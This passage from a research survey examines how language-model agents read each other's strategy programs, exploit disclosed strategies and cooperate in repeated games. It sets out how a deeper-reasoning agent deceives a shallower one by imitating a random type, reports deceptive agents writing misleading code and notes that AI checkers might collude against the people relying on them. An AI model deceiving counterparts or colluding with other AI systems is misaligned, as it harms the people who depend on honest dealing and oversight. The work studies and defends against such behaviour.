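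In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, greater transparency increased both the amount of cooperation that equilibria could support and the amount that emerged when successful programs spread through a population. They see this partly as a danger, because AI systems meant to check one another might cooperate against the people who rely on the checks.

### Language models as authors of programs

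Language models can already write and read such programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models understand them. They took 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma from a public software library and asked models whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player that always cooperates. In the hardest version, they replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

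| Model | Original code | Names scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6 | 84.2 |
| GPT-4.1, with step-by-step reasoning | 85.1 | 83.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 82.6 | 83.4 |
| GPT-4o mini, with step-by-step reasoning | 80.1 | 72.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, with step-by-step reasoning | 75.1 | 65.6 |

The strongest models lost little accuracy without the names, so they were mostly following the logic of the code. Step-by-step reasoning made a large difference, and without it GPT-4o mini got only 49.4 percent right on the original code. However, the test is simpler than the task a conditional cooperator faces, which is to predict whether the other program will cooperate with the cooperator's own program.

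An error rate of one in eight would also cause problems in practice. If two agents each read the other's code correctly 88 percent of the time and their errors are independent, both are right only about 77 percent of the time.

Moonshot's Kimi K2 then wrote programs for repeated play against another copy of itself. In each of ten stages, both agents wrote a program, and the two programs, which could read each other's code, played ten rounds. Before writing the next program, each agent saw its opponent's previous one. Some agents were told simply to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped.

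The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. In GPT-4o's classification of the programs, only the deceptive agents wrote feints (code whose main purpose is to mislead) with any frequency. The cooperative agents lost only moderately to the other two kinds.

The programs did most of their direct reading of code in the first stage. After that, the agents mainly adapted their programs to the opponent's past behaviour. In the prisoner's dilemma, they moved towards variants of tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Tit-for-tat needs no access to code, so much of the cooperation probably came from repetition rather than transparency.

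Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated what would happen if successful kinds of agent became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of only cooperative agents was stable, and so was a population of only deceptive ones. In a second game, where two players collect coins on a grid and can take each other's coins, agents that simply maximised their own payoff took over. These results come from one model whose instructions set its aims, so they show that a model can write such programs but not which programs agents would choose to write.

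### One step ahead, and no more

Exploitation differs from commitment in that the exploiter gains by predicting the other agent, not by restricting itself. An agent that reasons one level deeper than its opponent can exploit that opponent only if it knows the opponent's level. Zhang and Sarkar's money-request game, which pays a bonus of 24 for asking for exactly 2 less than the other player, shows why. The table gives the agent's payoff.

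| Agent asks for | Opponent at level 0 (asks for 70) | Opponent at level 1 (asks for 68) | Opponent at level 2 (asks for 66) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 (level 0) | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 68 (level 1) | **92** | 68 | 68 |
| 66 (level 2) | 66 | **90** | 66 |
| 64 (level 3) | 64 | 64 | **88** |

An agent exactly one step ahead of its opponent earns the bonus, but an agent two or three steps ahead earns less than one that doesn't reason at all. As in the guessing game, extra depth hurts only when the agent misjudges its opponent.

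Alon, Schulz and colleagues, in *Between prudence and paranoia*, found a similar effect in simulated agents. Agents whose depth of reasoning suited their opponent could deceive successfully and be reasonably sceptical, but those that reasoned too deeply became paranoid and lost both trust and reward.

### What it is worth to know the opponent's program

GENSTRAT measured the value of this knowledge directly. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 4 31B wrote complete strategies for 20 of the tournament's card games, as programs that always follow their own rules. Other models then played against these programs. In one version, the player's instructions described exactly what the opponent's program would do, and in the other they didn't.

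For five games, Shadarevian and colleagues could calculate the best and worst possible responses to each program, and they scored each player from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The matrix game in the first section shows how the scale works. Against an opponent who always goes left, the best response earns 2 and the worst earns −1. The equilibrium mix earns 0.2, for a score of only 0.4.

| Model | Opponent's program disclosed (95% interval) | Opponent's program hidden (95% interval) |
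|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.02 (0.82 to 1.28) | 0.81 (0.70 to 0.90) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.01 (0.80 to 1.25) | 0.71 (0.53 to 0.84) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 (0.37 to 0.72) | 0.53 (0.24 to 0.79) |

Scores above 1 come from luck in the cards. A third frontier model, which played only the disclosed version, scored 0.98. Frontier models can therefore exploit a disclosed strategy almost fully, at least in games small enough to solve. When the strategy wasn't disclosed, they fell short by 0.2 to 0.3. Llama did no better with the information than without it, so it was failing to use what it was given.

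Across all 20 games, GPT-5.4 gained 0.87 chips per game from disclosure and Llama gained 0.45, but only GPT-5.4's gain is statistically clear. A comparison based on the players' tournament ratings gave no evidence that stronger models benefit more from disclosure. These results also do not show that models could work out a hidden strategy. The experiments did not include repeated play, where a player could learn from the opponent's earlier moves.

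The programs in this experiment were also unusually easy targets. They couldn't change their strategy when the opponent exploited it, and the descriptions were always accurate. A human negotiator might lie about their strategy, and an AI agent might switch strategies as soon as it started losing.

Readable code therefore lets two agents trust each other in the prisoner's dilemma, but in a card game it lets the opponent work out how to win. The exception is an equilibrium strategy in a two-player zero-sum game, which keeps its guarantee even when a player publishes it, because the opponent learns the probabilities but not the next move.

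Language models may be easy to predict even when nobody discloses their code. The strongest ones rarely vary their answers, so anyone who had access to the same model and could guess its instructions could ask it what it would do in a given position. This would matter more in Chicken than in the solved card games, because an opponent who finds that a model always swerves can safely go straight.

### How a deeper agent deceives a shallower one

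An agent that knows how its opponent thinks can do more than predict its opponent's moves. Alon, Barnby and colleagues simulated this in a repeated bargaining game in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (2024; journal version, *ℵ-IPOMDP*, February 2026), using mathematical models as agents rather than language models.

In each of 12 rounds, a sender has one unit of money and offers part of it to a receiver. If the receiver accepts, they split the money that way, and if not, both get nothing. The receiver is a level-1 reasoner who believes that the sender must be one of three level-0 types. Two of them are selfish. They open with offers near zero and raise them after a rejection, up to a limit. The third makes offers at random. (The paper starts its own count at −1, so its labels are one lower.)

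The receiver rejects low offers from a selfish sender to push them up, but does best to accept everything from a random sender, because rejecting has no effect on later offers. A level-2 sender anticipates this and opens with a high offer, which a selfish sender would almost never make, so the receiver concludes that the sender is random. The sender then cuts its offers sharply. The receiver still believes the sender is random, because a random sender is equally likely to make any sequence of offers, and keeps accepting. The sender keeps between 40 and 70 percent more than the receiver expects.

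The method relies on the sender reasoning more deeply than the receiver and knowing the receiver in detail. A receiver who could model level-2 senders would recognise the pattern. *ℵ-IPOMDP* makes this gap in depth one of four conditions for deception. The others are that deceiving pays at least as well as any other policy, that the victim comes to hold false beliefs, and that those beliefs lead it to act against its own interests. The paper also notes that the sender needs a type to imitate. If the receiver had never considered a random sender, this trick would not work, though the sender might find another type to copy.

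### How a shallower agent can defend itself

A level-1 receiver can't work out what a level-2 sender is doing, but it can notice that something is wrong. Alon and colleagues gave the receiver two checks, one of which compares its total earnings with the range it would expect from each type of sender. A random sender offers 0.5 on average, so a long run of 0.1 offers falls outside the range for that type.

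The other check tests whether the pattern of offers looks typical. The receiver compresses the sequence with gzip, a file-compression program, and does the same with simulated sequences from each type. If a sender repeats the same low offer, its sequence shrinks much more than a sequence of random offers.

If the sender fails the checks for every known type, the receiver concludes that it faces someone it can't model and rejects every later offer. With eight rounds left and offers of 0.1, the sender then loses 7.2 and the receiver loses 0.8. A receiver that chose the best response in each round would accept the 0.1, so the threat works only because the receiver's program binds it to refuse.

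The defence also relies on the sender's depth, because a shallow sender that couldn't foresee the receiver's refusal would not be deterred. A deeper sender can simulate the receiver, so it foresees the refusal and avoids it by varying its offers and keeping the receiver's total high enough to pass. This shrinks the sender's advantage. In one setting, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40 percent.

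The protection can reduce the receiver's earnings. When the checks were strict and the sender was truly random, false alarms cut off the receiver's income. Against a deceptive sender that wanted to keep at least half of the money, most settings ended the dealings. Against a less demanding one, some settings cut the receiver's earnings by more than half compared with having no defence, while others did little harm. No single setting was best against every sender. The deeper agent also keeps some advantage, because it knows exactly where the limits are and can stay just inside them.

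An agent gives up less to defend itself in two-player zero-sum games. When the alarm goes off, the agent in the receiver's position switches to the strategy with the best guaranteed result, such as the 2/5 mix in the first section's game. An agent that can compute this strategy doesn't need to know anything about its opponent. Bargaining has no such safe strategy, because an agent that refuses a bad offer gets nothing.

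### Depth, gaps and verification

These effects would change in different ways if agents kept improving.

| Effect | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Finding the best response to a known strategy | The agent's own ability |
| Understanding another agent's code | The agent's own ability |
| Planting false beliefs in another agent | The gap in depth, and knowledge of the victim |
| Reasoning too far ahead of an opponent | The gap in depth, when the agent misjudges it |
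| Winning by committing first | Whether others can see the commitment and trust that it will hold |
| Cooperating through conditional commitments | Verification, plus enough ability to check the other program |

The effects that depend on an agent's own ability should grow with each model generation until they reach a ceiling. Frontier models already appear to be near that ceiling when they respond to known programs in small games. They can still get better at reading code, which could make conditional cooperation more practical between agents that show each other their programs.

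Effects that depend on the gap in reasoning depth between agents don't necessarily grow when every agent improves. If a sender is one level ahead of the receiver and both go up one level, the sender is still one level ahead and can look for a new way to deceive. If only the receiver goes up, the trick fails. People who deal with AI agents directly are in the worst position because they can't upgrade. They can protect themselves without outthinking the agent by walking away from offers that look wrong, though they will sometimes reject good ones.

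Deeper reasoning may have no effect on outcomes that depend on verification. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma where players can't read each other's code, level-1 and level-10 players both defect. In Chicken, even a perfect reasoner swerves for a driver who has visibly thrown away the wheel. A reliable way for agents to show what they are bound to do would change these outcomes. For example, an agent could hand its decision to a short program that both sides can inspect. If developers introduced this between two model generations, agents' behavior could shift sharply without any change in their scores on tests of strategic reasoning.

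## Do more competent agents cooperate less?

A rational player who cares only about its own payoff defects in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, so we might expect better strategists to cooperate less. If that were true, any forecast of rising strategic competence would also imply less cooperation.

### Models that think before they give

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested this directly. GPT-4o played one round of a public goods game in a group of four. Each player either kept its money or put it into a common pot, which the experimenters doubled and split equally among all four players. A player gets back only half of its own contribution, but everyone doubles their money if all four contribute.

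GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered immediately. When Li and Shirado made it work through five or six steps first, the rate fell by about 60 percent, and with fifteen steps it was 33 percent. Asking the model to reconsider its first answer had a similar effect. The content of the steps may explain part of the fall. GPT-4o wrote them itself, and the last step in the paper's example included making sure to serve its own interest. That step gives the model a goal as well as making it think longer.

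They then compared four pairs of models, in which only one model of each pair was built to reason at length. The table gives the percentage of 100 trials in which each model cooperated, with the reasoning model listed second.

| Pair | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 (OpenAI) | 95 / 16 | 96 / 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking (Google) | 96 / 3 | 100 / 2 |
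| DeepSeek V3 / R1 (DeepSeek) | 3 / 0 | 23 / 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking (Anthropic) | 100 / 96 | 99 / 93 |

Reasoning lowered cooperation in every pair of models. In the prisoner's dilemma, the drop was 79 points for OpenAI's models but only 4 for Anthropic's. DeepSeek V3 hardly cooperated even without reasoning.

Li and Shirado also had groups of GPT-4o and o1 play ten rounds without telling them that the game would repeat. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners because it free-rode on their contributions. As the rounds went on, GPT-4o contributed less and o1 contributed more, and the cooperation rate in evenly split groups settled below 50 percent. Groups of only GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, while groups of only o1 earned 740. Reasoning therefore helped an individual agent earn more than its partners but reduced what the group earned.

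### Newer models in one-shot dilemmas

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, most of them newer. They used GPT-5.1 to turn a public catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 short scenarios, each with the payoffs of one of six simple games. In one prisoner's dilemma, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same choice. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to limit them and Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate. The score is the percentage of choices that maximise the two sides' total payoff.

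On the 490 prisoner's dilemmas, GPT-4o cooperated 79 percent of the time and OpenAI's four newer models between 44 and 66 percent, which fits Li and Shirado's finding. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 9 percent of the time, DeepSeek V3.2 8 percent and Grok 4.1 Fast 2 percent. But Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated 98 percent of the time, so a highly capable model can be at either end of the range.

Payoffs alone can't explain these choices. GPT-5.2 cooperated in 59 percent of the prisoner's dilemmas and 31 percent of the stag hunts, and Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated in 98 percent of the prisoner's dilemmas and 70 percent of the stag hunts. A model that cared only about its own payoff would cooperate at least as often in the stag hunts, because cooperating can be the best response there but never in a prisoner's dilemma. The models may be reacting to the stories as much as to the incentives.

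Across all six games, the models failed to make the socially best choice 39 percent of the time. Cobben and colleagues changed the rules of the games, which improved outcomes by up to 31 percent, and mediation worked best.

### Why repetition changes the calculation

Defection is the only equilibrium of a single prisoner's dilemma, but many real interactions have no fixed last round. Suppose the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section continues after every round with probability *d*. In each round, both players get 3 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Both players use a strategy called grim trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects forever.

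Against grim trigger, a player who keeps cooperating expects 3/(1 − *d*) in total. One who defects gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + *d*/(1 − *d*). Cooperating yields at least as much when *d* is 1/2 or higher. In that range, two players who care only about their own payoffs can cooperate in equilibrium, and a perfect strategist has no reason to defect.

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, varied this probability in seven tournaments. In most of them, two language models played against ten classic strategies, including grim trigger. After each of five phases, strategies that scored well gained copies at the expense of those that scored badly. The prompt stated the chance that a match would end after each round. The table compares the expected total against grim trigger with what the newer pair of models did against the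 whole field. (The totals ignore a cap of 30 rounds, which matches rarely reached.)

| Chance of ending after each round | Points from always cooperating | Points from always defecting | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 14 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 12 | 8 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 4 | 5.3 | 2% | 96% |

Gemini's cooperation collapsed in the one setting where cooperating was less advantageous. GPT-4o mini cooperated most in that setting and had died out by the third phase. Where cooperation was advantageous, the newer, more capable Gemini cooperated more than its predecessor, Gemini 1.5 Flash, which had cooperated only 63 percent of the time at a 10 percent chance of the game ending and 47 percent at 25 percent. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each of these tournaments only once, and all the models are small.

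Gemini's success in the short game also lowered scores in the surviving population. By the last phase, Gemini held 16 of the 24 places, and a strategy that opens with defection held the other 8. Nearly every round must then have ended in mutual defection, which gives each player 1 point instead of the 3 for mutual cooperation.

### Ten rounds with a known end

If the players know which round is last, cooperation should break down. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so both players defect in it. Neither then has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Defecting in every round is therefore the only equilibrium outcome.

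Always defecting does poorly against many opponents in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Against tit-for-tat, it earns 5 + 9 = 14. Cooperating throughout earns 30, and cooperating for nine rounds before defecting earns 32, the maximum. A competent agent that expects tit-for-tat would therefore cooperate in 90 percent of rounds.

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Felipe Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games, most of them ten rounds long with the length announced. In the ten games about cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Scores for coordination and strategic depth varied much less between models, which Affonso interprets as convergence on competitive rationality. The similar scores may partly reflect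 easy tests, since the GENSTRAT tournament found large differences in competitive play.

Four of the models also played in GENSTRAT. Llama 3.3, by far the weakest card player, cooperated 20 percent of the time. The three strong players cooperated more, with Gemini 3.1 Pro at 36 percent, GPT-5.4 at 48 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 71 percent. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but these results show no sign that better strategists cooperate less.

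The models differ most clearly in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54 percent of the time in round nine and never in round ten, which is the best response to tit-for-tat. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in round ten, compared with 10 to 20 percent for people. Against tit-for-tat, it loses 2 points by doing so. Affonso suggests that Claude values cooperation for its own sake, but he concedes that it may not apply the last-round argument. The choices alone don't show which explanation is right.

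Reasoning made little difference here. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 40 percent of the time without extended thinking and 39 percent with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 28.5 to 26.5 percent with thinking, while DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 cooperated 37 percent of the time and V3 31 percent. The large drop that Li and Shirado found in single rounds didn't recur in these repeated games, though these are only three comparisons. Affonso also lists GPT-5 Mini as a model without thinking, but it does reason before answering, so his data don't cleanly separate reasoning models from the rest.

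### How much the developer explains

Affonso concludes that a model's developer explains more of the variation in cooperation than its size, reasoning or generation does. He reports group averages but no formal test, and his published rates support the claim only weakly. Grouping the 25 models by developer accounts for about 40 percent of the variance between them, but random grouping into seven groups of the same sizes would account for 25 percent on average. Separating the nine frontier models from the sixteen others, which are mostly small, accounts for 36 percent, compared with about 4 percent by chance. The frontier models cooperate 55 percent of the time on average, and the others 30 percent.

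That gap is also hard to interpret, because the frontier models played only against fixed strategies, while the others also played one another. Most of the models cooperate far more after the other player has cooperated, so their rates depend on whom they meet. Opponents cooperated in 72 percent of the rounds that Claude Opus 4.6 responded to and 50 percent of those that Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to. If Haiku had met Opus's mix and responded as it usually does, nearly half of the gap between them would disappear. (Some of the difference in opponents is the models' own doing, because a cooperative player gets more cooperation back.)

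The frontier models all faced the same kind of opponents, but their results differ by developer. Anthropic's four models are between 69 and 71.5 percent, OpenAI's three are between 23 and 54 percent, and Google's two are at 36 and 56 percent.

Even a model's own rate doesn't carry over well from one setting to another. Seven models appear both in Affonso's study and in GT-HarmBench:

| Model | Cooperation in Affonso's repeated games (%) | Cooperation in GT-HarmBench's one-shot prisoner's dilemmas (%) |
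|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70 | 98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69 | 75 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56 | 9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20 | 84 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6 | 66 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 49 |

The two Gemini models largely follow the theory of repeated games, cooperating when future rounds are at stake and defecting when they aren't. The GPT-5 models and Llama do the opposite. Gemini 3 Pro would therefore rank far above GPT-5 Mini in a test of cooperation with future rounds and far below it in a test without them.

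### Two kinds of convergence

Two papers from 2026 seem to disagree about how reasoning agents behave in repeated games. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, argues that reasoning agents approach a Nash equilibrium. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, report that agents cooperate instead of converging to a Nash equilibrium.

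Kang proves that agents who learn one another's strategies from the history of play, and gradually learn to best-respond, end up close to an equilibrium of the repeated game. The proof assumes, among other things, that each agent's list of possible strategies includes the one its opponent uses. To test the idea, he had two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B play 200 rounds of five games and checked whether they were at equilibrium in rounds 161 to 180. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents that answered directly were at equilibrium 60 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for agents that first predicted the other's next move and 88 percent for agents that simulated 20 rounds ahead.

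These scores count both mutual cooperation and mutual defection, because both are equilibria when a game has no fixed end, so they don't show whether the agents cooperated. Kang also ran a version in which the agents had to learn the payoffs from noisy results. Agents that predicted one move ahead and agents that simulated 20 rounds both scored 98 percent on the combined measure. When the prompt told them to expect a grim-trigger opponent, the agents that predicted one move ahead reached the cooperative equilibrium 0 percent of the time, so they had probably settled on defecting. The agents that simulated 20 rounds reached it 71 percent of the time, so looking further ahead made these agents more cooperative.

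Yao and colleagues measure cooperation against the equilibrium of a single round. In one of their games, a unit of a good is worth 15 to each of two buyers, and the price per unit equals the total quantity they buy. At the one-round equilibrium, each buys 5 units at a price of 10 and gains 25. If each buys only 3.75, the price falls to 7.5 and each gains about 28. Their agents, which ran on Google's Gemini Pro, each started by buying 5 units. One cut its purchase to 4 in the second round, the other followed, and by the fifth round both were buying 3.75. In the ninth round, one agent moved back towards its best response, and in the tenth it played it exactly.

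The agents' cooperation depended heavily on their instructions. Agents told to maximise their gain in the current round moved to the one-round equilibrium. In the paper's other game, agents bid for shares of a resource. The prompt that produced cooperation there explained that everyone gains if all lower their bids, and told the agents to match low bids and punish high ones. Agents without this advice tended to change their bids very slowly, so the cooperation in that game came largely from the prompt.

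The disagreement is mostly about what counts as equilibrium. Mutual restraint sustained by the threat of retaliation is cooperation by Yao and colleagues' measure. It is also an equilibrium by Kang's measure if the game has no fixed end. Both papers find that agents tend to reach the one-round equilibrium when they consider one round at a time, and can do better when they consider the future and expect the other side to cooperate. Equilibrium theory doesn't predict which outcome they will reach.

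Cooperation between agents isn't always good for other people. When the two buyers restrain themselves, forming what economists would call a buyers' cartel, the seller's revenue falls from 100 to about 56.

### What competence leaves open

An agent may also cooperate in a single round because it expects the other player to reason as it does. With the payoffs above, suppose the other player makes the same choice with probability *p*. Cooperating then earns 3*p* on average and defecting earns 5 − 4*p*, so cooperating pays more when *p* is above 5/7, or about 71 percent. (Many decision theorists reject this argument, because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's.)

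In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Cuhel, Za and Panos analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models. Models sometimes seem to cooperate more with copies of themselves. Cuhel and colleagues found that this happened because the models expected the other player's choices to match their own, and that they cooperated just as much with a stranger when they expected the same. More capable models might reason this way more often and might also meet more copies of themselves, so greater competence could raise cooperation even in one-shot games.

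Cuhel and colleagues also found that the same instruction to be rational pushed models from different families in opposite directions. After they had observed a model in 5 to 10 scenarios, their method could still explain about half of the variation in its behaviour in others (an average R² of 0.51). Because the method relies on the model's own choices, a developer can't use it to forecast the behaviour of a model that doesn't exist yet.

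Extrapolating past cooperation rates doesn't reliably predict how much future models will cooperate. In Affonso's games, OpenAI's mini models cooperated 50 percent of the time (GPT-4o mini), then 38.5 percent (GPT-4.1 mini), then 6 percent (GPT-5 Mini). A straight line through these rates would put the next mini model below zero, yet the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48 percent of the time. The rate for Google's Flash models rose from 8 to 28.5 to 57 percent over three generations, but it fell from 56 percent for Gemini 3 Pro to 36 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

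Training choices could produce swings like these, although Affonso notes that comparing finished models can't identify the cause. Experiments that change the training are better evidence. In Teo's work on the Qwen 2.5 family, instruction tuning raised opening contributions to a common pot, while model size had no detectable effect. The bargaining agents trained to earn more became stronger and less honest. So if a developer changes what it rewards, two versions of an agent could behave differently even though they score the same on strategic tests.

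A more competent agent should respond more accurately to how long a relationship will last and to whether the other side retaliates. If it aims only at its own payoff, it should therefore defect more in single encounters and cooperate more in long relationships with partners who reciprocate. Whether it has that aim depends on its training and its deployer's instructions, so a forecast of competence alone can't predict whether it will cooperate less.
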